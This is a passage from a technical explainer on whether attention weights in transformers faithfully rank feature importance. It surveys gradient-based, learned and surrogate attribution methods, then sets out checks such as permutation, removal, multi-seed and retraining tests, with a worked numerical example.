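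An older method, attention rollout, also multiplies matrices across layers but uses raw attention weights instead of the product of gradient and relevance. Rollout and raw attention give the same map for every class, while the method of Chefer and colleagues can produce different maps for a dog and a cat in the same picture.

They tested it on a vision transformer with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-ranked pixels are masked first and slowly when the lowest-ranked pixels are masked first.

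| Score | Top pixels first (lower is better) | Bottom pixels first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Relevance propagation without attention maps | 41.94 | 43.49 |
| New method, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| New method, attention weights in place of their gradients | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| New method, complete | 17.03 | 54.16 |

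Most of the improvement over raw attention came from the last layer alone, and following the signal through the other layers added one or two points. Standard relevance propagation did much worse than raw attention, so tracing the output backward is not enough by itself to improve on it. In a separate test on film reviews, the new method agreed better than the other methods with the passages people had marked as evidence, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

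A more recent successor, PR-XAI, runs PageRank on a graph built from attention and gradients. PageRank, originally a method for ranking web pages, scores an item highly when other high-scoring items link to it.

The rules for dividing relevance can themselves introduce errors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A recent rule for attention layers splits relevance equally between two multiplied quantities. It gives the three numbers 6, 6 and 12 if a program computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if the program computes 2 × (3 × 4). Yet setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the result by 24 in both cases.

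They then compared two ways of handling the attention weights in BERT. The first sends relevance back through both the value vectors and the weights. The second treats the weights as constants, so all the relevance goes back through the value vectors. The table gives each method's average correlation with leave-one-out.

| Method | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
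| Relevance through values and weights | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Relevance through values only | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Holding the weights constant helped most in the middle and late layers. On the film sentences, doing so in just one layer worked best around layers 6 and 10 of 12. Constant weights ignore how removing a word changes the attention that the other words receive, but this may be better than including a bad estimate of that effect. The rejected rule estimates it with a linear approximation, which can be far off when a whole word is removed. On full reviews, holding the weights constant made almost no difference, and a correlation of 0.26 is low for any method meant to stand in for leave-one-out.

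### Whether the sign is right

The paper *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* checks a more basic property. It takes the feature $x^*$ with the largest score $w(x^*)$, ignoring the sign, removes that feature and records the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction. The score fails on that example if:

$$w(x^*)\,\bigl[f(x) - f(x \setminus x^*)\bigr] < 0$$

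A method fails the test if a feature with a positive score was lowering the prediction or one with a negative score was raising it. In the earlier example with attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, raw attention fails because input 1 has the largest weight, but removing it raises the output from 1.2 to 1.67. Attention times gradient gives scores of 0.7, 0.8 and −0.3. It passes because input 2 has the top score and removing it lowers the output. The positive score on input 1 is still wrong, but the test does not detect this because it checks only the top feature.

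The paper applied the test to nine scores on six tasks, from sentiment analysis to questions about images, and averaged the results over three ways of removing a feature. Most of the scores produced many violations. Raw attention and attention times the length of the value vector did worst, which makes sense because neither can be negative. Attention times gradient had far fewer violations and passed in some special cases. More complex models tended to cause more violations. Four standard measures of faithfulness did not reveal these violations.

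Chefer and colleagues' method was one of the nine. Its final map also has no negative scores, because the method drops negative products during the calculation. It can still avoid violations by giving low scores to features that count as evidence against the class, but a user cannot tell those features from irrelevant ones.

### Learning how to combine the heads

All of these formulas are fixed in advance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, fit theirs to ablation results. Each head *h* gets a learned coefficient $\theta_h$, and the score of input *j* is a weighted sum of the attention it receives:

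$$\mathrm{score}_j = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{hj}$$

One approach combines attention weights into scores, using coefficients trained so that the scores predict how a language model's output changes when parts of the input are removed. After training, scoring a new text takes only its attention weights. The approach's reported results are on par with those of methods that run many ablations for every text.

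This addresses the problem of averaging heads equally, because heads that do not affect the prediction can get coefficients close to zero. However, the method needs a variety of heads. If a model had only one head, any positive coefficient would leave the ranking unchanged, including errors that come from ignoring the value vectors. The coefficients may also need refitting for new kinds of data, since JadAllah and colleagues found that the important heads in a tabular transformer changed from one dataset to the next.

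ExpNet (2026) uses a small neural network for the same job, which allows more complicated combinations of attention weights. Any such network learns to predict influence if its training targets are ablation results, but it learns plausibility if they are words that people marked as important, no matter how well it scores on new texts.

### A surrogate with two scores per word

Since a transformer on texts of varying length cannot be additive, Leemann and colleagues approximate it with a model that has a softmax of its own, called SLALOM. Each word $t$ gets a value $v(t)$, which is the output the word would produce alone, and an importance $s(t)$, which sets how much it counts beside other words:

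$$F(t_1,\dots,t_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(t_j)}}\; v(t_i)$$

SLALOM can fit the behavior that the additive model could not. If each word's value is BERT's output for that word alone and both words have equal importance, SLALOM predicts −0.05 for "worst perfect", close to BERT's 0.0. When the text contains only "perfect", repeating the word does not change SLALOM's output.

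Leemann and colleagues offer two ways to fit the scores. The faster one runs the model on random pairs of words and adjusts the scores until SLALOM reproduces the outputs. The more accurate one deletes random words from the text being explained and fits SLALOM to the model's outputs, much as LIME does. When they removed up to ten words from a text, SLALOM predicted the model's new output with up to 70% less error than the next-best method.

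The advantage is smaller for a plain ranking. To get one, they combine the two scores into $v(t_i)\,e^{s(t_i)}$. In a deletion test on film reviews, where lower is better, this averaged 0.032 over three models, the same as SHAP, against 0.041 for relevance propagation and 0.094 for LIME. They derive the combined score as the effect of slightly reducing a word's presence. A direct calculation gives a different expression, in which $\alpha_i$ is the word's softmax share:

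$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \lambda_i} = \alpha_i\,\bigl(v(t_i) - F\bigr)$$

The factor $\lambda_i$ is 1 when the word is fully present and 0 when it is absent. This is the same gap between an input and the average that determines the effect of removing that input in a single attention layer. The two rankings can differ when the output $F$ is far from zero, so it would be worth testing whether the second does better.

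### Changing the model

Another option is to build a model in which part of the explanation is also part of the calculation. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, do this for tables with a model called NAMformer. It keeps the transformer but adds a small separate network for each column:

$$\hat y = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} f_j(x_j) + g(x_1,\dots,x_J)$$

Each $f_j$ takes its column's token as input before the transformer mixes it with the others, so a user can plot $f_j$ as a curve showing how that term changes with the column's value. The transformer supplies $g$, which accounts for the rest of the prediction. Training randomly drops some of the terms to keep the model from relying on $g$ alone.

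Thielmann and colleagues tested the curves on simulated data, where the target was a sum of separate effects plus the product of all the features. With four features, one version of NAMformer recovered the true effects with an average $R^2$ of 0.918, compared with 0.653 for a neural model that had a separate network for each feature but no transformer. With nine features, the averages were 0.756 and 0.507. On eight real datasets, NAMformer predicted about as well as an FT-Transformer with the same settings.

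Their theoretical argument is weaker than these results because it relies on the case in which training drops every term but one. With nine features, a dropout rate of 0.1 and independent drops, a given term would be the only one kept about once in a billion draws. Each curve is also meant to capture the average outcome at each value of a column, which includes the effects of correlated columns. In the teicoplanin data, CK-MB could therefore have a steep curve even if it added little to a model that already had body weight and age. $g$ is also still a transformer with no simple explanation, so a curve describes the full effect of changing a column only where $g$ hardly changes.

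Supervised attention keeps the usual model but trains it to focus on regions chosen by people. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, use image datasets in which an outline marks the object. They add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,(\beta - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average heat-map value inside the outline and $\beta$ is the average outside it. The heat-map comes from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients and internal activations, so the method does not supervise softmax weights, although the paper calls the heat-map attention.

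On test photographs of pets, a vision transformer's heat-maps overlapped the outlines by 80.2%, compared with 3.2% for a similar method that took its target regions from another model. High overlap is not evidence of faithfulness, because the penalty trains the network to produce it. A network might learn to produce a tidy heat-map and still use the background. Hundal and colleagues therefore measure separately how much the highlighted regions influence the decision. They report an improvement of more than 35% over recent work on that measure, which is more relevant here than overlap.

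*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for faithful attribution in language models. The attribution must predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated error, and the intervention must be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. Ordinary ablation often violates the second condition. Sun raised the same concern about inputs with missing words.

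Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in randomly masked tokens, with anywhere from none to all of a text masked. A text with a masked word is therefore a normal input, so the drop in the output score after masking a word measures the word's influence without that distortion. The model also has a layer that writes each output score as a sum of contributions from more than 33,000 named concepts, plus a remainder. Changing one concept's contribution at that layer changes the score by exactly the same amount. The loss in performance seems modest. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

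Training with masks makes the effects of removing individual words meaningful, but it does not make those effects additive. A list of scores could therefore match the effect of removing each word alone and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing two words together.

### Whether this is still attention explaining the model

The better results above are not good evidence that attention weights explain predictions. For the gradient-based scores, much of the improvement comes from the gradient. Eggen and colleagues compared raw attention weights, and the gradients with respect to those weights, with Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint effect of two words, on a few selected sentences. The raw weights correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the Shapley values, while the gradients correlated more strongly. SLALOM does not use the model's attention weights, and it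 works even on Mamba, a language model without attention, though less reliably. Steerling-8B's word scores come from masking.

The best evidence for attention comes from the learned coefficients of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, because their scores for a new text use only attention weights. Their results suggest that the weights of all the heads together contain a good deal of information about influence. But the researchers needed ablations to learn how to combine those weights, and the equal average used in most published rankings is only one way to do it.

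Someone who has the model can largely ignore the question of what to call these scores, because a backward pass takes little compute and the best score is whichever one most closely predicts measured effects. The question matters more to a reader of a published heat-map of raw attention weights, who cannot apply any of these corrections without the gradients, the value vectors or the model itself.

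## Checks to run before trusting an attention ranking

The right checks depend on what an analyst wants to claim. Suppose a hospital's model gives blood pressure the most attention among its predictors of stroke. People could draw three different conclusions from that, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim about | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its predictions depend more on blood pressure than on any other column | Change blood pressure in the trained model's inputs |
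| The data | Blood pressure carries more information about stroke than any other column | Train new models with and without the column |
| The world | Lowering blood pressure would prevent strokes | A trial, or a causal analysis with stated assumptions |

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against inferring the third claim from the first. Most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference. These associations can be interpreted as causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers rarely state those assumptions. The analyst should also decide whether the claim concerns one prediction or an average over many, since a ranking that is right on average can be wrong for individual rows.

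### Checks that need no new training

One check compares the attention ranking with a ranking by a simple statistic calculated from the table, such as each column's variance or its correlation with the target. The analyst tests both rankings against measured effects, such as how much the predictions change when each column is shuffled. If the simple statistic matches those effects as well as attention does, the weights have added nothing. In the gene experiments, variance matched the measured effects better than attention did. Even when attention does better than the statistic, it may still rank features poorly, because the statistic may be a poor guide too.

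Comparing an attention ranking with another model's ranking is a riskier check, because the other ranking may be wrong. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) simulates data in which some columns affect the outcome and others are noise. When the correlations between columns were uneven, a random forest's built-in importance scores, averaged over 1,000 runs, were highest for the noise columns. An attention ranking that disagreed with that forest's ranking could well be the better one.

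Next, the analyst can replace the learned attention weights with equal ones in the trained model and rerun the test rows. If hardly any predictions change, the learned weights cannot explain them. The analyst can compare predictions row by row, since accuracy alone could hide individual changes. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead retrained their models with equal weights, which tests whether the task needs attention.

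Another check is to replace each row's weights with the average weights over the whole dataset. If the predictions change little under this replacement but a lot under equal weights, the layer works much like a set of fixed multipliers, and the next layer's coefficients matter as much to a ranking as the weights do. A large change under either replacement shows that the weights matter, but not whether their order is right. It may also overstate how much they matter, because unfamiliar weights can give later layers inputs unlike any in training.

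If the attention layer weights a latent embedding, the analyst has to trace the top-ranked coordinates back to the inputs before making claims about features. The analyst can use gradients through the encoder to find which inputs a coordinate probably depends on, then shuffle those inputs and rerun the encoder to confirm it. A coordinate can't be traced this way if no small group of inputs accounts for it.

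*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) scores latent coordinates and passes the scores back to the columns in fixed shares, given by the squared entries of the square root of the covariance matrix. For two standardized columns with a correlation of 0.8, those entries are 0.8 and 0.2, so each column gets 80% of one coordinate's importance and 20% of the other's. A learned encoder rarely has such fixed shares. Even when a coordinate can be traced back to columns, the trace shows only what the coordinate contains, and the prediction may depend on just part of that.

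### A worked example

The next check is permutation importance. Here are invented results for a model with five features:

| Feature | Attention weight | Accuracy lost when shuffled | Rank by attention | Rank by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.01 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.09 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.06 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.00 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 0.08 | 0.02 | 5 | 3 |

Six of the ten pairs of features have the same order in both rankings, so Kendall's tau is (6 − 4)/10, or 0.2. A random ordering of five features would have a tau at least this high 41% of the time. Most of the disagreement comes from A, which has the most attention but the second-smallest effect on accuracy. A is in three of the four reversed pairs. Without it, five of the remaining six pairs agree and tau rises to 0.67.

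A low tau alone would not show that an attention ranking is unreliable, because established methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The analyst should first rule out noise. On a test set of 1,000 rows, an accuracy loss of 0.01 is ten extra errors, and another shuffle might produce four or sixteen. Averaging over many shuffles would show whether A ranks below E on these rows. The analyst should also record how much the predicted probabilities change, since shuffling A might change them considerably without moving many across the decision threshold.

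Next, the analyst can check whether A has a near-duplicate by looking for a column that correlates strongly with it, or by trying to predict A from all the other columns, which also detects combinations of columns that together nearly duplicate A. If D has a correlation of 0.97 with A, a model that has both may use both, and shuffling A alone then leaves D in place to support the prediction.

For example, if A and D are identical and the model uses their average, shuffling A alone changes the average by half the difference between A's old and new values. Shuffling both columns together changes it by the whole difference, so the squared change is four times as large. The drops in accuracy can differ by even more, because half the shift may be too small to change many classifications.

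The next test is therefore to shuffle A and D together, taking both values from the same row so that they still match. For comparison, the analyst should also shuffle A with an unrelated column such as E, which would cost about 0.03 if the two losses simply add up. The result for A and D could go either way:

- If the joint loss is still about 0.01, the duplicate was not hiding anything. A's attention weight is a poor guide to its effect on accuracy, and the analyst should look at A's value vectors and the later layers for the reason.
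- If the joint loss is, say, 0.08, the model does depend on what A and D have in common. As a group they have 0.52 of the attention and rank second by loss, just behind B. Five of the six pairs among the group, B, C and E now agree, so tau is 0.67.

Retraining the model without A would not settle this, because the new model could rely on D instead. *Disentangled Feature Importance* reports simulations in which a column's leave-one-out score shrank for this reason when it had a correlation of 0.8 with another column.

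*AquaSense-ICS* (2026) deals with the same problem in a water-monitoring dataset, where four sensor columns each had five altered copies. Tree models split importance among copies arbitrarily, so the paper adds up the SHAP scores of each column and its copies. Temperature then accounts for 50.1% of the total and dissolved solids for 33.0%. The four sensors kept their order in a new model trained without the copies. This gives some confidence in the ranking but not in the model, because its labels were defined using the same columns it took as input.

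*Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) also recommends scoring near-duplicate columns as a group, using expert knowledge or clustering to form the groups. Shuffling a group's columns together is a safer way to rank it than adding up its attention weights, which would have favored the noise columns in the 512-column test of TabPFN.

### Removing the top-ranked features

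A removal test checks several features at once. The analyst removes the top 10% of the ranking from the trained model's inputs, then the top 20% and so on, and records how much the output changes each time. The analyst then repeats the procedure with randomly chosen features and averages the results over many draws to get a baseline. The ranking fails the test if removing its top features changes the output no more than removing random ones. Removing the bottom-ranked features should change the output less than removing random ones.

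The result can depend on the cut-off, the number of top-ranked features removed. In the worked example, removing A causes a loss of 0.01, while removing one feature at random causes an average loss of 0.036, so the attention ranking fails with one feature removed. If the losses are additive, removing A and B causes a loss of 0.10, compared with an average of 0.072 for a random pair, so the ranking passes with two removed. Passing at one cut-off therefore doesn't show that the features within the top group are in the right order.

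Removal can also create the unusual inputs that Sun warned about. If the analyst replaces a child's height with the average for all patients, the model may have to handle a three-year-old who is 165 centimeters tall. Repeating the test with several replacements, such as the average, a value from a random row and one from a similar row, shows how much the result depends on the replacement. Correlated features are a problem for the same reason as in the worked example. The direction of the change also matters because it can show that a top-ranked feature was evidence against the prediction.

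### Criteria that rank explanations in opposite orders

Researchers usually summarize tests on a fixed model with a score. For the model's score $s(x)$ for the predicted class and a set $R$ of top-ranked features, two common ones are:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(R \text{ only})$$

A good set of features has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. A third score, infidelity, uses the attribution values $\phi$ themselves. It changes the input by random amounts $I$ and compares the predicted change in the score with the actual one, so lower is better:

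$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi \cdot I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\right)^2\right]$$

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of these criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no features, all switched on, and a score of 20. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, and use the top two features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

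| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one test. The first exactly matches the effects of the four single removals, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, while features 2 and 3 alone produce 7. Removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the score the most, although removing either one alone has the least effect.

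Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight criteria for faithfulness in a common form and trace the disagreement among them to different assumptions about what an explanation means. A list of top features could mean that the prediction depends on those features, or that they are enough to support it. The word "faithful" could describe either, so the researchers argue that people have to choose a criterion that suits the use and justify the choice.

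The case study is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the main reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. A Shapley method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting just the credit history or just the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. An applicant whose credit use was misreported would have no reason from the notice to check it.

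Infidelity is a poor fit for attention rankings because attention weights are not in the units of the model's output. Multiplying all the weights by ten would change their infidelity but not the ranking. Comprehensiveness suits a claim that the prediction depends on the top features, and sufficiency suits a claim that those features are enough to produce it. An analyst should choose between these two metrics before seeing the results.

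### Several random seeds

Training the model again with different random seeds shows whether the ranking belongs to the method and data or to one training run. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, propose a test for each pair of features that needs at least five models. With $\bar{\Delta}$ for the average difference between the two features' scores over $M$ models and $\hat\sigma$ for its standard deviation, they compute:

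$$Z = \frac{|\bar{\Delta}|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{M}}$$

Under one test, the order of two features is considered unreliable if $Z$, the average difference between their attention weights across training runs divided by its standard error, is below 1.96. For example, if A's attention weight minus B's is 0.15, −0.16, 0.08, −0.05 and 0.23 in five runs, the average is 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.156, and $Z$ is 0.72, which is too low to report that A outranks B.

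A high $Z$ shows that the average difference across models is probably real, but a user typically has only one model, and its order may differ. By Caraker and colleagues' approximation, when five models give a $Z$ of 1.96, the order still flips in about 19% of single models. The usual threshold for a t-test with five values is also higher, at 2.78. It is simpler to report how often the order flipped.

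Two features swap ranks often only when they are correlated and similarly important. In XGBoost models of a breast cancer dataset, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places by SHAP score in 48% of comparisons between seeds. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance swapped in only 2%. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete when features are collinear, because equally good models can rank such features in opposite orders. Averaging over models restores stability but produces ties.

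Their evidence on attention is limited, and they call it preliminary. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on film-review sentences with five seeds and ranked words by the attention they received. The rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.956, but the order of 14.5% of adjacent word pairs was unstable, including "not" and "bad". All five models started from the same pretrained weights, so models trained from scratch could vary more. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* reports that the predictions of tabular transformers varied more across seeds than those of simpler models, which is another reason to repeat the training.

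An attention ranking that varies between models may still be faithful to each one, as may be true of Wiegreffe and Pinter's eight models, and a stable ranking may repeat the same error every time.

### Planted noise and duplicate columns

The analyst can also add columns whose role is known, such as shuffled copies of real columns, which have realistic values but no link to the target. If a real feature ranks below these noise columns after the model is retrained, its attention weight is not evidence that it is important. A tabular foundation model can process the altered table without retraining, so the check takes less compute.

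*DualFlexKAN* (2026) reports an attention ranking for a standard synthetic dataset with five relevant features and five noise features. Four relevant features ranked highest, but a noise feature ranked slightly above the fifth. The paper attributes this to chance correlations in a limited sample. If so, the model may have learned to use the noise feature, and the ranking may correctly reflect that. Shuffling that feature's values in the trained model would help check this, because the predictions would change if the model used the feature.

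*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) measures "noise feature mass", the share of total attribution that falls on noise features. On three synthetic tasks, SHAP's share was 0.160, 0.409 and 0.496. The baseline for these figures is the share that equal scores for all features would give, which is 0.75, 0.75 and 0.70, because noise made up 15 of the 20 features in the first two tasks and 14 in the third.

Some of that attribution to noise may be correct. On the second and third tasks, Katakam's network classified every training row correctly, even though random noise had altered some labels. It classified only about 85% of new rows correctly, so it must have memorized some of the noise, perhaps with the help of the noise columns. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) avoid this ambiguity in *XAI-Units* by setting a network's weights by hand, so they know exactly how it uses each feature. But a method can pass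 on simple handmade networks and still fail on a trained one.

Another check is to add an exact copy of a feature and see whether the ranking changes. If a feature's rank changes a lot when the analyst copies it or another column, the ranking depends on how many versions of the same measurement the table includes. In the worked example, suppose the attention layer gives a copy of A the same score before the softmax as A, and the other scores don't change. A and its copy then each get a weight of 0.4/1.4, or 0.286. Their total rises from 0.40 to 0.57, and B's weight falls from 0.25 to 0.18, although the table contains no new information. Retraining may offset some of this. A ranking that passes this test may still have the same problem with natural near-duplicates, which are harder to spot.

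### Removing features and retraining

The check that takes the most compute is to remove the top-ranked features from both the training and test data in steps, training a new model at each step. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test, called ROAR. Like the removal test on sTabNet, it avoids giving the model unfamiliar inputs, but it evaluates a different model from the one the analyst wanted to explain, a limitation noted in the paper.

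ROAR therefore mainly tests a claim about the data. If A and D are near-duplicates and the original model used only A, removing A barely lowers the new model's accuracy because it can use D instead, so a faithful ranking with A at the top scores poorly.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, reduce this problem by recalculating the ranking after every step. They mask the top 10% of words, retrain, rank the remaining words with the new model, mask the next 10%, and continue. Once "great" has gone from a film review, a faithful method should move "liked" up the list. They score each method by the area between its accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. A score of 0 means no better than random, and 100 means that the first step removes everything useful. These are the results for recurrent models with attention:

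| Task | Attention | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of anemia in hospital notes | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 |
| Film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| Film-review sentences | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 |
| Questions needing one fact | 66.5 | 66.1 | 59.1 |
| Questions needing two facts | 75.4 | 66.3 | 34.6 |
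| Questions needing three facts | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 |

Attention did better than random masking on every task and was among the best methods on all but the film-review sentences. This is some of the better evidence for attention in text models, and it comes from the same kind of model and data that Jain and Wallace used. However, only the first 10% of the masked words are chosen using the original model's attention weights. Madsen and colleagues say that the test evaluates an architecture, not a particular trained model. They conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so it can't be assumed in a new setting.

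Masking words can leak the correct label. If a method picks the words that support each review's correct label, masking them removes "bad" from negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones. The word "bad" then becomes a sign of a positive review, and accuracy can rise. Attention weights should leak less because they don't depend on which label the analyst wants to explain. In a table, removing the same columns from every row avoids the leak.

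*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports a related flaw. The researchers tested three gradient-based methods on three image datasets by removing the 90% of pixels with the highest scores and retraining. All three did worse than random removal. The researchers blame negative scores. A pixel that counts as evidence for another class gets a negative score, so it survives the removal, and it may still show part of the object. The new model learns from these leftover pixels and stays accurate.

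The researchers' main remedy is to keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest, which should preserve accuracy if the ranking is good. Instead of retraining the whole model, they briefly fine-tune only the original model's final layer, using 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, which they say is 100 times faster. Because the earlier layers do not change, the test stays closer to the model under study. In this test, integrated gradients did best on all three datasets, as the researchers had expected from theory.

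Agreement with theory is weak support for a test, particularly since integrated gradients used the same baseline value that the test used to blank out pixels. But on Swin-T, an image transformer, integrated gradients did little better than random, while a version that averaged over noisy inputs did well. Cai and colleagues did not test attention weights. These weights are never negative, so sorting by them can remove strong evidence against a class along with evidence for it. Attention should therefore largely avoid the sign problem, though redundant features are still a problem.

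Retraining can also fail to separate good rankings from bad ones. Katakam replaced the top 5% to 50% of columns with their averages and retrained on two real tables, one about income and one about credit card defaults. Across five methods, the area under the accuracy curve ranged only from 0.394 to 0.401 on the income table and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit card table. A score in the same range for attention would have been little reason to trust it. A test like this needs a random ranking for comparison, to show that it can detect a poor ranking.

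### What to report with a ranking

Sarpong and Commey argue that researchers should publish a ranking together with the assumptions behind it. For attention, a reader needs at least the following:

- the claim, and whether it concerns single predictions or an average
- the layers, heads, query position and rows behind the weights, and how the analyst combined them
- any step before the attention layer that mixed, grouped or removed features
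- the model's accuracy on new data, and the change in its predictions with equal attention weights
- the number of training runs, and how often the leading features changed places
- groups of correlated features, with the effect of shuffling each group together
- the removal test, including the replacement values, the cut-offs and the results for random features
- any check that the ranking failed

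Caraker and colleagues suggest telling readers to treat correlated features as interchangeable and reporting the estimated flip rate. For the invented model, if shuffling A and D together lowered accuracy by 0.08, the report could state that loss along with their correlation of 0.97. Shuffling B lowered accuracy by 0.09, and shuffling C lowered it by 0.06. A had more attention than B in three of five training runs, so their order is unsettled, and there is no good reason in the data to rank A above D.
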